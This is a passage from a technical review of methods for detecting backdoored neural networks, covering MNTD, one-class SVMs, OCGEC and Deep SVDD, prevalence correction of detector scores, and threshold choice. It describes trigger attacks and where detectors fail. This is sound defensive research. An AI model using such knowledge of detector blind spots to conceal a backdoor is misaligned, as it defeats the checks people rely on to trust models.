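| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15, language | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

The two teams may not have used the same test models, so small differences mean little. The low scores in round 13 are more informative. Huster and colleagues explain that the training and test models in that round had different triggers and distributions. Their detector did little better than guessing, and only one team got an AUC above 0.8, using a form of trigger inversion. The statistics-based detector did worst in round 18, on malware classifiers.

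Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis worked less well on large models when they kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed. A large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, whereas a small one needs a few conspicuous changes. But the researchers warn against reading too much into this trend, because different architectures are hard to compare and larger networks also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid fitting noise.

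### Converting a score to a new prevalence

Let x stand for whatever the detector sees of a model, either its query responses or its weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is backdoored are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

odds(backdoored | x) = P(backdoored) / P(clean) × P(x | backdoored) / P(x | clean)

The likelihood ratio compares how often backdoored models look like x with how often clean models do. It doesn't depend on how common backdoored models are. Only the first factor, the prior odds, changes between the training set and the repository. If a share π of the training models were backdoored and the prevalence in use is p, the defender can divide out the old prior odds and multiply in the new ones:

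new odds = old odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In a balanced training set π is one half and the old prior odds are 1. A score s then corresponds to odds of s / (1 − s), and the corrected probability is

q = s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p))

Suppose a balanced detector gives a model a score of 0.95, which means odds of 19 to 1 that it is backdoored. If 1% of models are backdoored, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. If 0.1% are backdoored, the corrected odds are 19 to 999, a probability of 2%.

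| Score from a balanced detector | Probability at 10% prevalence | at 1% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

The row for 0.95 matches the precision of the detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, because both multiply the odds by 19. But precision is an average over all flagged models, while the correction applies to one model at a time. A model with a score of 0.9999 deserves far more attention than one at 0.95, even though both are flagged. The table also shows that a model is as likely as not to be backdoored when its balanced score equals 1 − p.

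For a logistic regression such as the linear weight classifier, the correction changes only the intercept. The detector computes the log-odds as a sum, so multiplying the odds by p / (1 − p) means adding the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p) to that sum. This lowers every log-odds score by 4.6 at a prevalence of 1% and by 6.9 at 0.1%.

### When a missed backdoor costs more than a false alarm

A probability of 16% may or may not be enough to reject a model. Let C_miss be the cost of accepting a backdoored model and C_false the cost of flagging a clean one. Accepting a model with corrected probability q has an expected cost of q × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false. Flagging is cheaper when

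q / (1 − q) > C_false / C_miss

Combining this with the correction gives a rule for the original balanced score:

s / (1 − s) > [(1 − p) / p] × [C_false / C_miss]

Rarity raises the threshold, and a high cost for misses lowers it.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Threshold on the balanced score at 1% prevalence | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 10 times | 0.91 | 0.99 |
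| 100 times | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 times | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Keeping the default threshold of 0.5 when only 0.1% of models are backdoored means treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. That could be reasonable for a model that will steer vehicles, if an alarm only leads to another scan. It would be a poor choice for a public repository that deletes every flagged model.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. Xu and colleagues point out that trying to remove a backdoor from a clean model wastes computation and can substantially reduce its accuracy. A second scan might take very little time. In their tests, Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds for a digit classifier, compared with over eight days for the 250-class model mentioned earlier. The right threshold could therefore differ between two tasks with the same prevalence and detector. A team that can inspect only a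 fixed number of models, say 50 a month, can skip the calculation and inspect the 50 with the highest scores.

### Changing the training set instead

A defender could also build the expected prevalence into training, for example by resampling the collection. To reach 1% by discarding backdoored models, someone with MNTD's shadow models would keep all 2,048 clean ones and only 21 of the backdoored ones. That would discard almost half of a collection that took a lot of compute to train, and most of the variety in its triggers. Using 99 copies of every clean model would reach the same ratio without discarding anything, but the copies would add no new information.

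Reweighting has the same effect as copying and takes less compute. During training, the defender multiplies the penalty for each backdoored model by p / π and the penalty for each clean one by (1 − p) / (1 − π). With balanced data (π = 0.5) and a prevalence of 1% (p = 0.01), the weights are 0.02 and 1.98. The 2,048 backdoored models together then count as much as 41 examples with a weight of 1, but the detector still trains on 2,048 different triggers.

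With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, reweighting and correction should give the same probabilities. Minimising cross-entropy on the reweighted collection pushes the outputs towards the probability of a backdoor at the new prevalence, which is what the correction calculates. Correction is more convenient because it works for any prevalence, while reweighting requires choosing one before training.

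They can differ when the classifier is too simple to fit both kinds of model well. Reweighting then makes it fit the clean models more closely and the backdoored ones less closely, which may change which models score highest. This might reduce false alarms where they matter most. In MNTD, reweighting would also change the queries, since they come from the same minimisation, and this could do harm. At a prevalence of 1%, a classifier that gives every model a score of 0.01 has an average penalty of 0.06, compared with 0.69 for one that gives every model 0.5 on balanced data. With so little penalty left to reduce, training might barely move the queries from random noise. Xu and colleagues report no results for other ratios, so both effects remain conjectures.

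Using both methods would count the rarity of backdoors twice. A detector trained with weights for a 1% backdoor rate already produces probabilities for that rate, and correcting them again would lower a 50% probability of a backdoor to 1%.

### What the correction leaves unsolved

The correction multiplies every model's odds by the same number, so it never changes their order. Among the ten models scored earlier, a clean one had a score of 0.70 and a backdoored one 0.60. At a prevalence of 1%, these become 2.3% and 1.5%, so the clean model still scores higher. The AUC stays at 88%, and each threshold on the new scale has the same TPR and FPR as a corresponding threshold on the old one. The correction is useful for showing a defender how unreliable a weak detector's alarms are, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

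The arithmetic also requires calibrated scores, meaning that in a balanced collection, 95% of the models that score about 0.95 should be backdoored. Detectors can rank models well without being calibrated. A detector that assigned every model a 50% probability of being backdoored would have a cross-entropy of 0.69, regardless of how many models were backdoored. In TrojAI's round 16, the linear weight classifier had the same cross-entropy despite an AUC of 0.89. In round 18, the detector based on weight statistics had an AUC of 0.72 and a cross-entropy of 0.97, so its ranking was informative, but its probabilities were worse than assigning 50% to every model. Reese and colleagues attribute such results to occasional wrong predictions made with high confidence.

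Overconfidence does the most damage when backdoors are rare. Suppose that, in a balanced collection, a detector gives a score of 0.999 to a group of models of which only 95% are backdoored. At a prevalence of 1%, the correction would give each of these models a 91% probability of being backdoored, when the true figure is 16%. The clipping that TrojAI's teams used to protect their cross-entropy causes underestimates instead. If a detector never reports more than 0.99, the corrected probability can't exceed 9% at a prevalence of 0.1%, however strong the evidence was before clipping.

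Defenders can recalibrate a detector by fitting a curve that maps its scores to the frequency of backdoors among held-out shadow models. But a few hundred models are too few to check scores near 1. In a balanced collection, only one in 1,000 models that score 0.999 should be clean. Xu and colleagues kept 256 models of each kind for validation, which is not enough to distinguish a correct 0.999 from a score that should have been 0.99. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the model has a 50% chance of being backdoored if 0.999 is correct, but only a 9% chance if the score should have been 0.99.

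Shadow models may also be the wrong models to calibrate on. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the target models were much more accurate than the shadow models. MNTD's high AUC on the target models shows that it still usually ranked backdoored models above clean ones. But the scores could have shifted together, for instance if MNTD gave all the better-trained models slightly lower backdoor scores. Such a shift would not change the AUC, but it would make every corrected probability wrong.

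New types of attack cause a more basic problem, because a balanced detector learns a likelihood ratio between clean shadow models and only the backdoored ones that the defender thought to make. If a model with a new type of backdoor looks clean to the detector, it might get a score of 2%, which the correction lowers to 0.02% at a prevalence of 1%. The correction uses the right prevalence, but the detector had no evidence about this attack, so the defender becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

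How often this happens depends on how much the new attack differs from the old ones. Huster and colleagues trained their detector on small image classifiers with one of two triggers, a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested it on the other. With sorted weights, its AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. Together with MNTD's results on unfamiliar triggers, this suggests that a new trigger shape alone doesn't necessarily defeat a balanced detector, though Round 13 shows that larger changes can.

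### A test in which half the models raised alarms

In *BARBIE* (2025), Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared a new detector, which examines internal representations, with MNTD and other detectors. For each dataset, they trained MNTD on 512 clean and 512 backdoored shadow models with the same architecture as the models under inspection. For each of four image datasets, they made 200 clean models and 200 backdoored ones per type of attack. They report MNTD's TPR and FPR for the 56 resulting combinations of attack and dataset.

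The two rates add up to nearly 100% every time. The lowest sum is 96.7% and the highest is 100.0%.

| Attack and dataset | MNTD's TPR | MNTD's FPR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite trigger, one source class, road signs | 94.9% | 4.9% | 99.8% |
| Patch trigger, digits | 62.1% | 37.8% | 99.9% |
| Patch trigger, small colour pictures | 40.8% | 58.9% | 99.7% |
| Narcissus attack, small colour pictures | 22.0% | 77.9% | 99.9% |

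When a test has equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the share of all models flagged is half the sum of TPR and FPR. By this calculation, MNTD flagged almost exactly half the models in every test, whether or not it could tell them apart. A fixed threshold would be very unlikely to do that. It would also give a similar FPR for each attack on the same dataset, since the clean models don't depend on the attack. On digits, Zhang and colleagues' own detector has an FPR of 2.29% for every attack, while MNTD's ranges from 23% to 79%.

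Setting the threshold at the median score, which marks the top half of each test set as backdoored, would produce this pattern. Zhang and colleagues explain how they chose thresholds for the six other rival methods but not for MNTD, so the cause is uncertain.

A forced half-and-half split makes the results hard to compare with those of detectors that had an FPR of around 5%, but it doesn't explain all of MNTD's poor results. If MNTD had ranked the models well, flagging the top half would have given a high TPR and a low FPR, as it did for the composite trigger on road signs. On CIFAR-10, it flagged more clean models than backdoored ones in 11 of the 14 tests. Neither a different threshold nor a correction for prevalence can fix a ranking that poor. Xu and colleagues had reported AUCs of 92% and 95% on the same dataset with a smaller network and four times as many shadow models. The network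 size, the number of shadow models or the choice of attacks might account for the gap.

A median cut would be far more harmful on an unbalanced set of models. Suppose ten of 1,000 models are backdoored and a perfect detector ranks all ten at the top. The cut flags 500 models, the ten backdoored ones and 490 clean ones. The TPR is 100%, the FPR is 49.5% and the precision is 2%, which is the highest precision any detector could reach with this cut. A random ranking would catch about five of the ten, with a precision of 1%, so a perfect ranking only doubles the precision. With 500 clean and 500 backdoored models, the same detector and cut would make no mistakes.

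Correcting the scores for prevalence would not help here, because it preserves the order of the models. The same 500 would still lie above the median, even if their corrected probabilities were all tiny. A median cut also makes whether a model is flagged depend on the rest of the batch, and it would flag 500 models out of 1,000 even if all of them were clean.

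## Training on clean models only, with a one-class SVM over query responses

A one-class detector trains only on clean models, so the defender doesn't have to invent triggers. For digit recognition, this would also save about seven of MNTD's 14 hours of preparation. But the training set has no examples of how a backdoor changes a model.

The usual tool is the one-class SVM (OCSVM), which Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) introduced in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*. It takes examples of a single kind, here the joined query responses of clean shadow models, and looks for a simple region that contains most of them. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, a longer report on the same method by Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, states the goal in terms of ν, a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks in advance. A new example of the same kind should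 fall outside the region with probability no more than ν.

### The boundary, the origin and the kernel

Write x_i for the query responses of clean model i, and n for the number of clean models. The OCSVM gives a model with responses x the score ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩, where Φ turns the responses into a new set of features and w holds one weight per feature. A model counts as normal if its score reaches a threshold r. Training picks the w and r that minimise

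½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, r − ⟨w, Φ(x_i)⟩) − r

The last term favours a high threshold. The middle term penalises every clean model that scores below the threshold, in proportion to the shortfall. The first term keeps the weights small, since otherwise the scores and the threshold could grow together without limit.

In feature space, the points that score exactly r form a flat boundary at a distance r/‖w‖ from the origin, where every feature is zero. Training pushes this boundary away from the origin while keeping most clean models on the far side. *Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks* (Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla, 2018) describes the method as treating all the data as positive examples and the origin as the only negative one.

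That would be a strange choice for raw query responses, because a backdoored model's responses have no reason to be close to zero. The kernel is what gives the origin a useful meaning. With the common Gaussian kernel, the similarity of two models is

k(x, x′) = exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²)

The kernel value is 1 for identical responses and approaches 0 as they differ more. It equals the inner product ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, so the OCSVM never calculates Φ. The origin has an inner product of 0 with every model's Φ(x), so it represents something that resembles none of the models.

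With a kernel, the score becomes Σ α_i k(x_i, x). The weights α_i are zero or positive, add up to 1, and can't exceed 1/(νn). The score is therefore a weighted average of the inspected model's similarities to the clean models, and many of the weights are usually zero.

The defender also has to choose σ, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the squared distance between two typical clean models is 2, then σ² = 5 gives them a similarity of 0.00005. Clean models then look unlike one another, and a new one will probably fall outside the region. If σ is very small, the region becomes a single ball that covers the clean models and any gaps between clusters of them. Researchers often use known anomalies to choose σ. Chalapathy and colleagues chose σ for the OCSVM in their comparison based on performance on a tenth of the test data, but a defender with only clean models can't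 do this.

### A worked example with 200 clean models

Suppose a defender has 200 clean shadow models and sets ν to 0.05, so that νn = 10. Each unit of shortfall then adds 1/10 to the objective. If the threshold r rises by a small step d while the scores stay fixed, the last term improves by d and the middle term worsens by d/10 for each model already below the threshold. With four models below, the net improvement is 0.6d, so the threshold should rise. With 12 below, the net loss is 0.2d, so it should fall. The two effects balance when ten models are below, so the best r lies between the tenth and eleventh lowest scores. Chalapathy and colleagues prove that, in general, the best threshold is the ν-quantile of the scores.

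Each weight α_i is at most 0.1 and the weights add up to 1, so at least ten models must have a weight above zero. Every model outside the boundary has the maximum weight of 0.1, so at most ten can be outside. In general, ν is an upper limit on the share of training models outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share that determine where it lies.

If r is 0.4, a target model with an average similarity of 0.6 passes and one with 0.1 raises an alarm. About 5% of new clean models trained the same way as the shadow models should also raise alarms. The share may well be higher, because the boundary fits the particular 200 models in the training set. Even a 5% false alarm rate is far too high when backdoors are rare.

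With 200 training models, lowering ν below 0.5% does not change the OCSVM's boundary, so ν = 0.1% and ν = 0.01% give the same one. Below 0.5%, νn is less than 1, so no training model may fall outside the boundary. The upper limit on each weight, 1/(νn), is then above 1 and has no effect, because the weights sum to 1. A defender who needs an FPR as low as 0.1% has to set the threshold with a separate, much larger set of clean models.

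When the detector trains only on clean shadow models, the parameter ν is an allowance for false alarms, though it is easy to confuse with the share of backdoored models the defender expects to find. Chalapathy and colleagues set ν to the known share of anomalies in each of their datasets. That makes sense for data that mix normal and anomalous examples, but clean shadow models include no anomalies to exclude.

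### MNTD's one-class neural network

Xu and colleagues use the OCSVM to explain one-class training, but their own one-class detector replaces the kernel with a neural network, following Chalapathy and colleagues. Earlier systems often trained one network to extract features and then fitted an OCSVM to them. Chalapathy and colleagues object that the features are then learned without regard to the boundary. They replace ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ with ⟨w, g(Vx)⟩, where V holds the weights of a hidden layer and g is its activation function, and add a penalty on the size of V. Training alternates between adjusting the weights with r fixed and resetting r to the ν-quantile of the new scores.

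MNTD's version tunes the queries as well. With m clean shadow models, it looks for the classifier parameters θ, threshold r and query set X that minimise

½ l₂(θ) + (1/(νm)) Σ max(0, r − META(R_i(X); θ)) − r

Here l₂(θ) measures the size of the classifier's parameters, and R_i(X) again stands for the responses of shadow model i. Unlike the balanced objective, this one has no labels b_i, because every shadow model is clean. A high score here means that a model resembles the clean ones, whereas in the balanced detector it suggests a backdoor.

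Jiang and colleagues call this variant MNTD-OCC and say it uses the OCSVM algorithm. That description is imprecise, because Xu and colleagues' published results come from a neural network, not a kernel method. The OCSVM's objective is convex, so any minimum that training finds is the best one, but Chalapathy and colleagues acknowledge that the neural version lacks this guarantee.

In some cases the neural version's objective has no minimum. Suppose every clean model gives the single response 2. An OCSVM without a kernel, with weight w, would give each model a score of 2w and set the threshold there, so its objective would be ½w² − 2w, which is lowest at w = 2. A network with one hidden unit, no activation function, and weights v and w gives the score 2vw. If v and w both equal t, the threshold is 2t² and the objective is ½t² + ½t² − 2t² = −t², which keeps falling as t grows. The result then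 depends on when training stops. MNTD also tunes the queries, which gives it another way to raise the scores, but it is unknown whether this affected its results.

### Sixteen comparisons on the same target models

Xu and colleagues tested the one-class and balanced versions against the same attacks. Nine tests used attacks of the kinds jumbo learning simulates, with either a small trigger pasted onto the input or a faint one blended into all of it. Three used all-to-all backdoors, which make the model classify triggered inputs from each class as the next class.

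The other four used attacks that don't poison the training data. In a parameter attack, the attacker retrains a finished model on inputs reconstructed from the model itself. In a latent attack, the attacker releases a model that shows no malicious behaviour until its recipient fine-tunes it for a new task. For the latent attack, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned both the shadow and target models before inspecting them.

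| Task and attack | One-class AUC | Balanced AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, pasted | 61.63% | 99.77% |
| Digits, blended | 50% or less | 99.99% |
| Colour pictures, pasted | 63.99% | 91.95% |
| Colour pictures, blended | 73.77% | 95.45% |
| Spoken commands, pasted | 87.45% | 99.90% |
| Spoken commands, blended | 85.91% | 99.83% |
| Electricity records, pasted | 94.36% | 98.10% |
| Electricity records, blended | 99.98% | 99.98% |
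| Film reviews, inserted phrase | 50% or less | 89.23% |
| Digits, all-to-all | 97.09% | 99.95% |
| Colour pictures, all-to-all | 70.38% | 98.62% |
| Electricity records, all-to-all | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| Digits, parameter attack | 50% or less | 99.99% |
| Colour pictures, parameter attack | 50% or less | 98.87% |
| Digits, latent attack | 98.83% | 99.07% |
| Colour pictures, latent attack | 50% or less | 92.78% |

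The balanced detector beats the one-class version in 15 tests and ties it in one. Most of its leads are large, and in five tests the one-class version does no better than guessing. A few leads are trivial, such as the 0.02 points on all-to-all backdoors in electricity models, which amounts to about 13 of the 65,536 possible pairings of 256 clean models with 256 backdoored ones.

The last seven rows are the strongest evidence against one-class training. Jumbo learning produces none of these attacks, so a detector that makes no assumptions about attacks should have had its best chance here. But the balanced detector led in all seven and never fell below 92%, while the one-class detector scored 50% or lower in three.

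The 16 results are not fully independent, since tests on the same task share a training set and probably the same clean target models. The entries of "50% or less" also don't give the exact AUC, and Xu and colleagues say only that some results were worse than random guessing. An AUC of 10% would mean that the detector reliably ranked backdoored models as more normal than clean ones, and reversing its scores would give 90%. But a defender without backdoored examples couldn't know that the scores needed reversing.

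### A rerun by Jiang and colleagues

Jiang and colleagues tested the one-class version again to compare it with their own detector. They used German road signs instead of handwritten digits and added two kinds of attack. One draws its settings at random, as in jumbo learning, and the other, WaNet, triggers the backdoor by slightly warping the input.

| Task | Pasted | Blended | Random settings | WaNet |
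|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 76.17% | 73.43% | 73.83% | 50% or less |
| Colour pictures | 65.23% | 76.56% | 72.66% | 50% or less |
| Spoken commands | 88.67% | 85.94% | 87.11% | 81.25% |
| Film reviews | 50% or less | not tested | 52.73% | 50% or less |

The AUC never reaches 90%. The tasks rank in the same order as in the earlier paper, with spoken commands first by a wide margin, then pictures, then film reviews. The tests did not include electricity records, on which the one-class version had done best.

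The agreement between the two papers may be weaker evidence than it looks. Jiang and colleagues report AUCs of 73.27% and 78.61% for Activation Clustering, another rival method, on road signs. Xu and colleagues had reported exactly these two figures for the same attacks on handwritten digits. Results on two different datasets would be very unlikely to match that closely twice, so some of the numbers may have carried over from one paper to the other. It is safer to treat the rerun as partial support than as an independent replication.

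### Why clean models alone can fail

Xu and colleagues left the failures for future work. Two explanations seem plausible, and the paper's measurements allow a rough test of each, but both remain conjectures.

Tuning queries on clean models alone does not push them to expose backdoors. The balanced detector adjusts its queries until clean and backdoored shadow models respond differently, whereas the one-class objective favours queries that draw similar, high-scoring responses from clean models. For handwritten digits, the tuned queries looked like ordinary digits, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the need to fit the clean models as well as possible. Such queries are poor probes because a backdoored model also classifies ordinary digits correctly.

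If this is the reason, the one-class version should do best where planting the backdoor also disturbs the model's behavior on unaltered inputs. The third column below shows how much worse the backdoored target models performed than clean ones on those inputs.

| Task and attack | Clean targets' lead over clean shadow models (points) | Clean targets' lead over backdoored targets (points) | One-class AUC |
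|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pasted | 3.3 | 0.1 | 61.63% |
| Digits, blended | 3.3 | 0.2 | 50% or less |
| Colour pictures, pasted | 22.0 | 0.1 | 63.99% |
| Colour pictures, blended | 22.0 | 1.8 | 73.77% |
| Spoken commands, pasted | 17.4 | 0.2 | 87.45% |
| Spoken commands, blended | 17.4 | −0.1 | 85.91% |
| Electricity records, pasted | 16.2 | 1.7 | 94.36% |
| Electricity records, blended | 16.2 | 2.3 | 99.98% |
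| Film reviews, inserted phrase | 2.1 | 0.2 | 50% or less |

The electricity models fit this explanation well. Their backdoors did the most damage to ordinary performance on average, and the one-class version found them most easily. On colour pictures, too, the blended trigger did more damage than the pasted one and was easier to detect. Spoken commands don't fit, because the AUC was about 86% although the backdoors hardly changed the models' accuracy. (The electricity leads are differences in AUC on the models' own task, and the others are differences in accuracy, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.)

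The other explanation is that the SVM scores clean target models as outliers too. The clean shadow models for a task differ only in their random starting weights, so the region around them may be narrow. The target models are also more accurate than any of the shadow models. If all the target models fall well outside the region, a model's score may depend more on how well it trained than on whether it has a backdoor.

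The second column of the table is evidence against this being the main cause. Digits and film reviews have the smallest differences between shadow and target models but the lowest one-class AUCs. Electricity records have a difference of 16 points and the highest AUCs. The all-to-all result on digits is also hard to explain this way. The one-class version scored 97% there and at most 50% on blended triggers, presumably with the same clean target models in both tests. If those clean models had looked too unusual to rank properly, both scores should have been low.

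The AUC can be high even if the detector flags many unusual clean models. If every clean electricity model fell outside the boundary and every backdoored one fell even further outside, the AUC would be 100%, but a defender who kept the threshold r from training would flag every model. Even the AUC of 99.98% is therefore no evidence of a low FPR at that threshold.

Two experiments would help separate the explanations. Fitting a one-class classifier to the responses from the balanced detector's queries would show how much the queries matter, though the method would no longer use only clean models. Training the clean shadow models on as much data as the target models would show how much the difference in quality matters.

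### One-class learning as binary classification

One-class training uses no backdoored models, but it still makes a hidden assumption about what they look like. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) starts from a common definition of an anomaly as an example in a region where normal examples are sparse. Because "sparse" needs a comparison, the paper introduces a reference distribution μ and defines h(x) as the density of normal examples at x divided by the density of μ there. An example x is anomalous if h(x) is at or below a chosen level ρ.

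They then turn this into an ordinary classification problem. With probability s = 1/(1 + ρ), draw an example from the normal data and label it "normal". Otherwise, draw one from the background and label it "anomalous". By Bayes' rule, the probability that an example at x has the label "normal" is

s h(x) / (s h(x) + 1 − s)

This exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s = ρ, so the best possible binary classifier for the invented problem has the same boundary as the best possible anomaly detector.

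For backdoor detection, the normal data are the query responses of clean models. The anomaly detector uses the same likelihood ratio as the balanced detector, but with a background distribution in place of the distribution of backdoored models' responses. Steinwart and colleagues observe that many popular methods implicitly use a uniform background, under which an anomaly is equally likely to be any possible response.

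Which models the detector flags depends heavily on the background. For example, suppose each model gives one response between 0 and 1. Among clean models, 80% respond between 0.8 and 1, spread evenly, and the rest are spread evenly below 0.8. Clean responses are then four times as dense as a uniform background above 0.8 and a quarter as dense below it. With ρ = 1, the detector flags every model that responds below 0.8.

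Now suppose that backdoored models respond between 0.85 and 0.95. The detector misses all of them. A background confined to that range would be ten times as dense there as a uniform one, and clean models would be only 0.4 times as dense as the background. The detector would then flag the whole range, catching every backdoored model but also flagging 40% of the clean ones. The clean models are the same in both cases, so the defender could not have chosen between the two rules from the clean data alone.

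The equivalence also lets the defender train a detector by sampling artificial negatives from the background, labeling them "anomalous" and fitting a standard binary SVM, with the two classes weighted according to ρ. Steinwart and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, this converges on the correct boundary as the number of samples grows. Practitioners had long added artificial anomalies as a rule of thumb, but the proof justifies this only when the anomalies are sampled from the chosen background and the classifier's weights match ρ. Steinwart and colleagues warn that other ways of sampling may lead to bad results.

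Steinwart, Hush and Scovel tested the method on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, summarised as 12 features for each of 11,664 hours. They trained the SVM on 4,000 real records and 10,000 points drawn uniformly from the possible range. *Density Level Detection is Classification*, the shorter of their papers, reports that it beat the one-class SVM at every value of ρ they tried. However, the performance measure favoured the new method because it combined the share of real records flagged with the share of uniform random points accepted, and the one-class SVM doesn't use such points. Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge in the longer paper that this may penalise the one-class SVM. The measure also involved no intrusions, so it doesn't show which method would catch more of them.

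Uniform negatives would work less well for query responses, which have many more dimensions (100 for a digit classifier). If clean models' responses stayed within half of the possible range on every entry, a uniform random point would fall in that region about once in 10³⁰ tries. Almost any boundary would separate these points from clean models, so training would not force the boundary to be tight enough to exclude a backdoored model that behaves almost normally.

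Steinwart and colleagues also distinguish two uses of anomaly detection. In the first, the user is free to define an anomaly as whatever is sparse relative to a chosen background, so the background can't be wrong. In the second, the examples belong to real but hidden classes, such as intrusions and normal traffic, and the background can be wrong. A detector can then be excellent at finding sparse regions but very poor at separating the classes. They add that results on one such problem are almost no help in predicting results on another.

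Every model is either clean or backdoored, even though the detector isn't told which, and the attacker can strongly influence where the backdoored models' query responses lie. This is consistent with the wide range of MNTD's one-class results, from 50% or less to 99.98%. The high scores on electricity records are genuine, but they are weak evidence that the method will do as well on another task.

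### Using a few anomalies, or artificial ones

Some methods keep the one-class approach but add limited information about anomalies. Outlier exposure trains a detector on normal examples and a large, varied set of examples from elsewhere, such as photographs of unrelated subjects for an image classifier. These outside examples don't have to resemble the anomalies found in use, as long as the detector can learn from them which kinds of difference matter. A rough equivalent for backdoor detection would be a set of networks altered in other ways, such as by training on some wrong labels, though the detector might then learn to find badly trained models instead of backdoored ones.

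Deep SAD uses a small number of labelled anomalies. It extends Deep SVDD, a one-class method that trains a network to place normal examples close to a central point. If d is an example's distance from the centre, a normal example adds d² to the training penalty and a labelled anomaly adds 1/d². Training therefore pulls normal examples towards the centre and pushes anomalies away from it. For example, an anomaly adds 4 to the penalty at a distance of 0.5, but only 0.25 at a distance of 2.

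A defender with 2,048 clean models and 20 backdoored ones could train a detector with Deep SAD. A binary classifier trained on the same models might learn only what distinguishes those 20, and could classify a new kind of backdoored model as clean. Deep SAD learns to map clean models close to a central point, so it has some chance of flagging a model that resembles neither group. Like other one-class methods, it could also wrongly flag a clean model from an unfamiliar source, since that model may be far from the centre too.

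Jumbo learning belongs to the same range of methods, because its 2,048 backdoored shadow models are samples from an artificial background, like the random points in the network-traffic test. Uniform sampling picks random responses, most of which no working network would give. Jumbo learning instead picks a random attack, trains a network with it, and records that network's responses. Its samples therefore resemble the responses of backdoored networks, at least for attacks of roughly that kind, but each one requires a training run.

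Equal numbers of clean and backdoored shadow models correspond to ρ = 1. If the expected prevalence of backdoored models is p, setting ρ to p/(1 − p) has the same effect as the correction in the previous section, so that correction works for any detector with an explicit background. An OCSVM has no explicit background, and its parameter ν controls only how many clean models fall outside its boundary.

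The defender could also draw the background from more than one source, such as 90% of the negatives from jumbo learning and 10% from a much broader collection of altered networks. Near the jumbo models, the detector would behave much like MNTD. Where neither clean nor jumbo models are common, the broad part would dominate and the detector would raise an alarm, as a one-class detector should. The theorem of Steinwart and colleagues allows such a mixture but doesn't specify what the broad part should contain.

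## One-class detectors built on weights and internal representations

One-class MNTD may have done badly because clean and backdoored models respond too similarly to queries. A defender who has the model file can read its weights and record what its hidden layers compute, and these might differ between clean and backdoored models even when their responses match. Jiang and colleagues built a one-class detector on weights, and Zhang and colleagues built one on internal representations. Both groups report far better results than one-class MNTD achieved. But the results depend heavily on how the detector converts a network into a list of numbers, and backdoored models probably influenced the design of both detectors.

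### OCGEC's graph of filters

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that a network slides across its input. OCGEC, a detector by Jiang and colleagues, turns each filter into a graph node that stores the filter's weights, and connects each node to every node in the next layer. A network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters becomes a graph with 96 nodes and 2,048 edges. If the filters in the second layer are three pixels wide and high, each second-layer node holds 32 × 3 × 3 = 288 numbers.

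A masked graph auto-encoder then compresses the graph. It masks 75% of the nodes, and an encoder passes information along the edges to produce a short vector for each node. A decoder uses these vectors to reconstruct the missing weights. To reconstruct them well, the encoder has to learn regularities in how the weights of clean networks relate to each other. After this pre-training, OCGEC averages the node vectors within each layer and concatenates the averages into one vector, z, for the whole network.

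Networks with the same architecture have the same edges, so only the weights stored at the nodes can distinguish a clean network from a backdoored one. Averaging within a layer makes the order of its filters irrelevant, which solves part of the reordering problem described earlier. But swapping two filters also swaps two input channels in every filter of the next layer, which changes the numbers stored at the nodes.

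### Deep SVDD and its useless best solution

OCGEC draws its boundary with Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which fits the smallest sphere around clean examples and at the same time adjusts the encoder that places them. With k clean models, it looks for the encoder weights W, centre c and radius R that minimise

R² + (1/(νk)) Σ max(0, ‖z_i − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2)‖W‖²

The first term keeps the sphere small, the second penalises clean models that lie outside it, and the third discourages large encoder weights. As in the OCSVM, ν controls how many clean training models may fall outside. After each pass through the training models, Jiang and colleagues reset c to the average of the z_i and set R so that a share ν of the models lies outside the sphere. The detector flags any target model that lies outside the sphere.

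The sphere is closely related to the OCSVM's flat boundary. With a Gaussian kernel, Φ(x) has length 1 for every model, so ‖Φ(x) − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2⟨c, Φ(x)⟩. A smaller distance from c therefore means a higher score. Unlike the OCSVM, Deep SVDD can also change the features.

That freedom allows a useless solution. If every encoder weight is zero, all networks get the same z, the centre equals z, and the radius is zero. The objective then reaches its minimum, zero, but the detector can't tell any two models apart. OCGEC presumably avoids this because training starts from the pre-trained encoder and lasts at most ten passes.

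This makes OCGEC's stopping rule more important than it looks. The rule ended training after two passes without improvement and relied partly on the test-set AUC. Stopping at a lucky moment would not by itself add much to the AUC. With 128 models of each kind, the best of ten independent detectors that guess at random would have an average AUC of about 56%. The larger problem is that a defender with only clean models can't compute an AUC, and can't rely on the training objective instead because it can keep improving while the encoder collapses.

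### OCGEC's results

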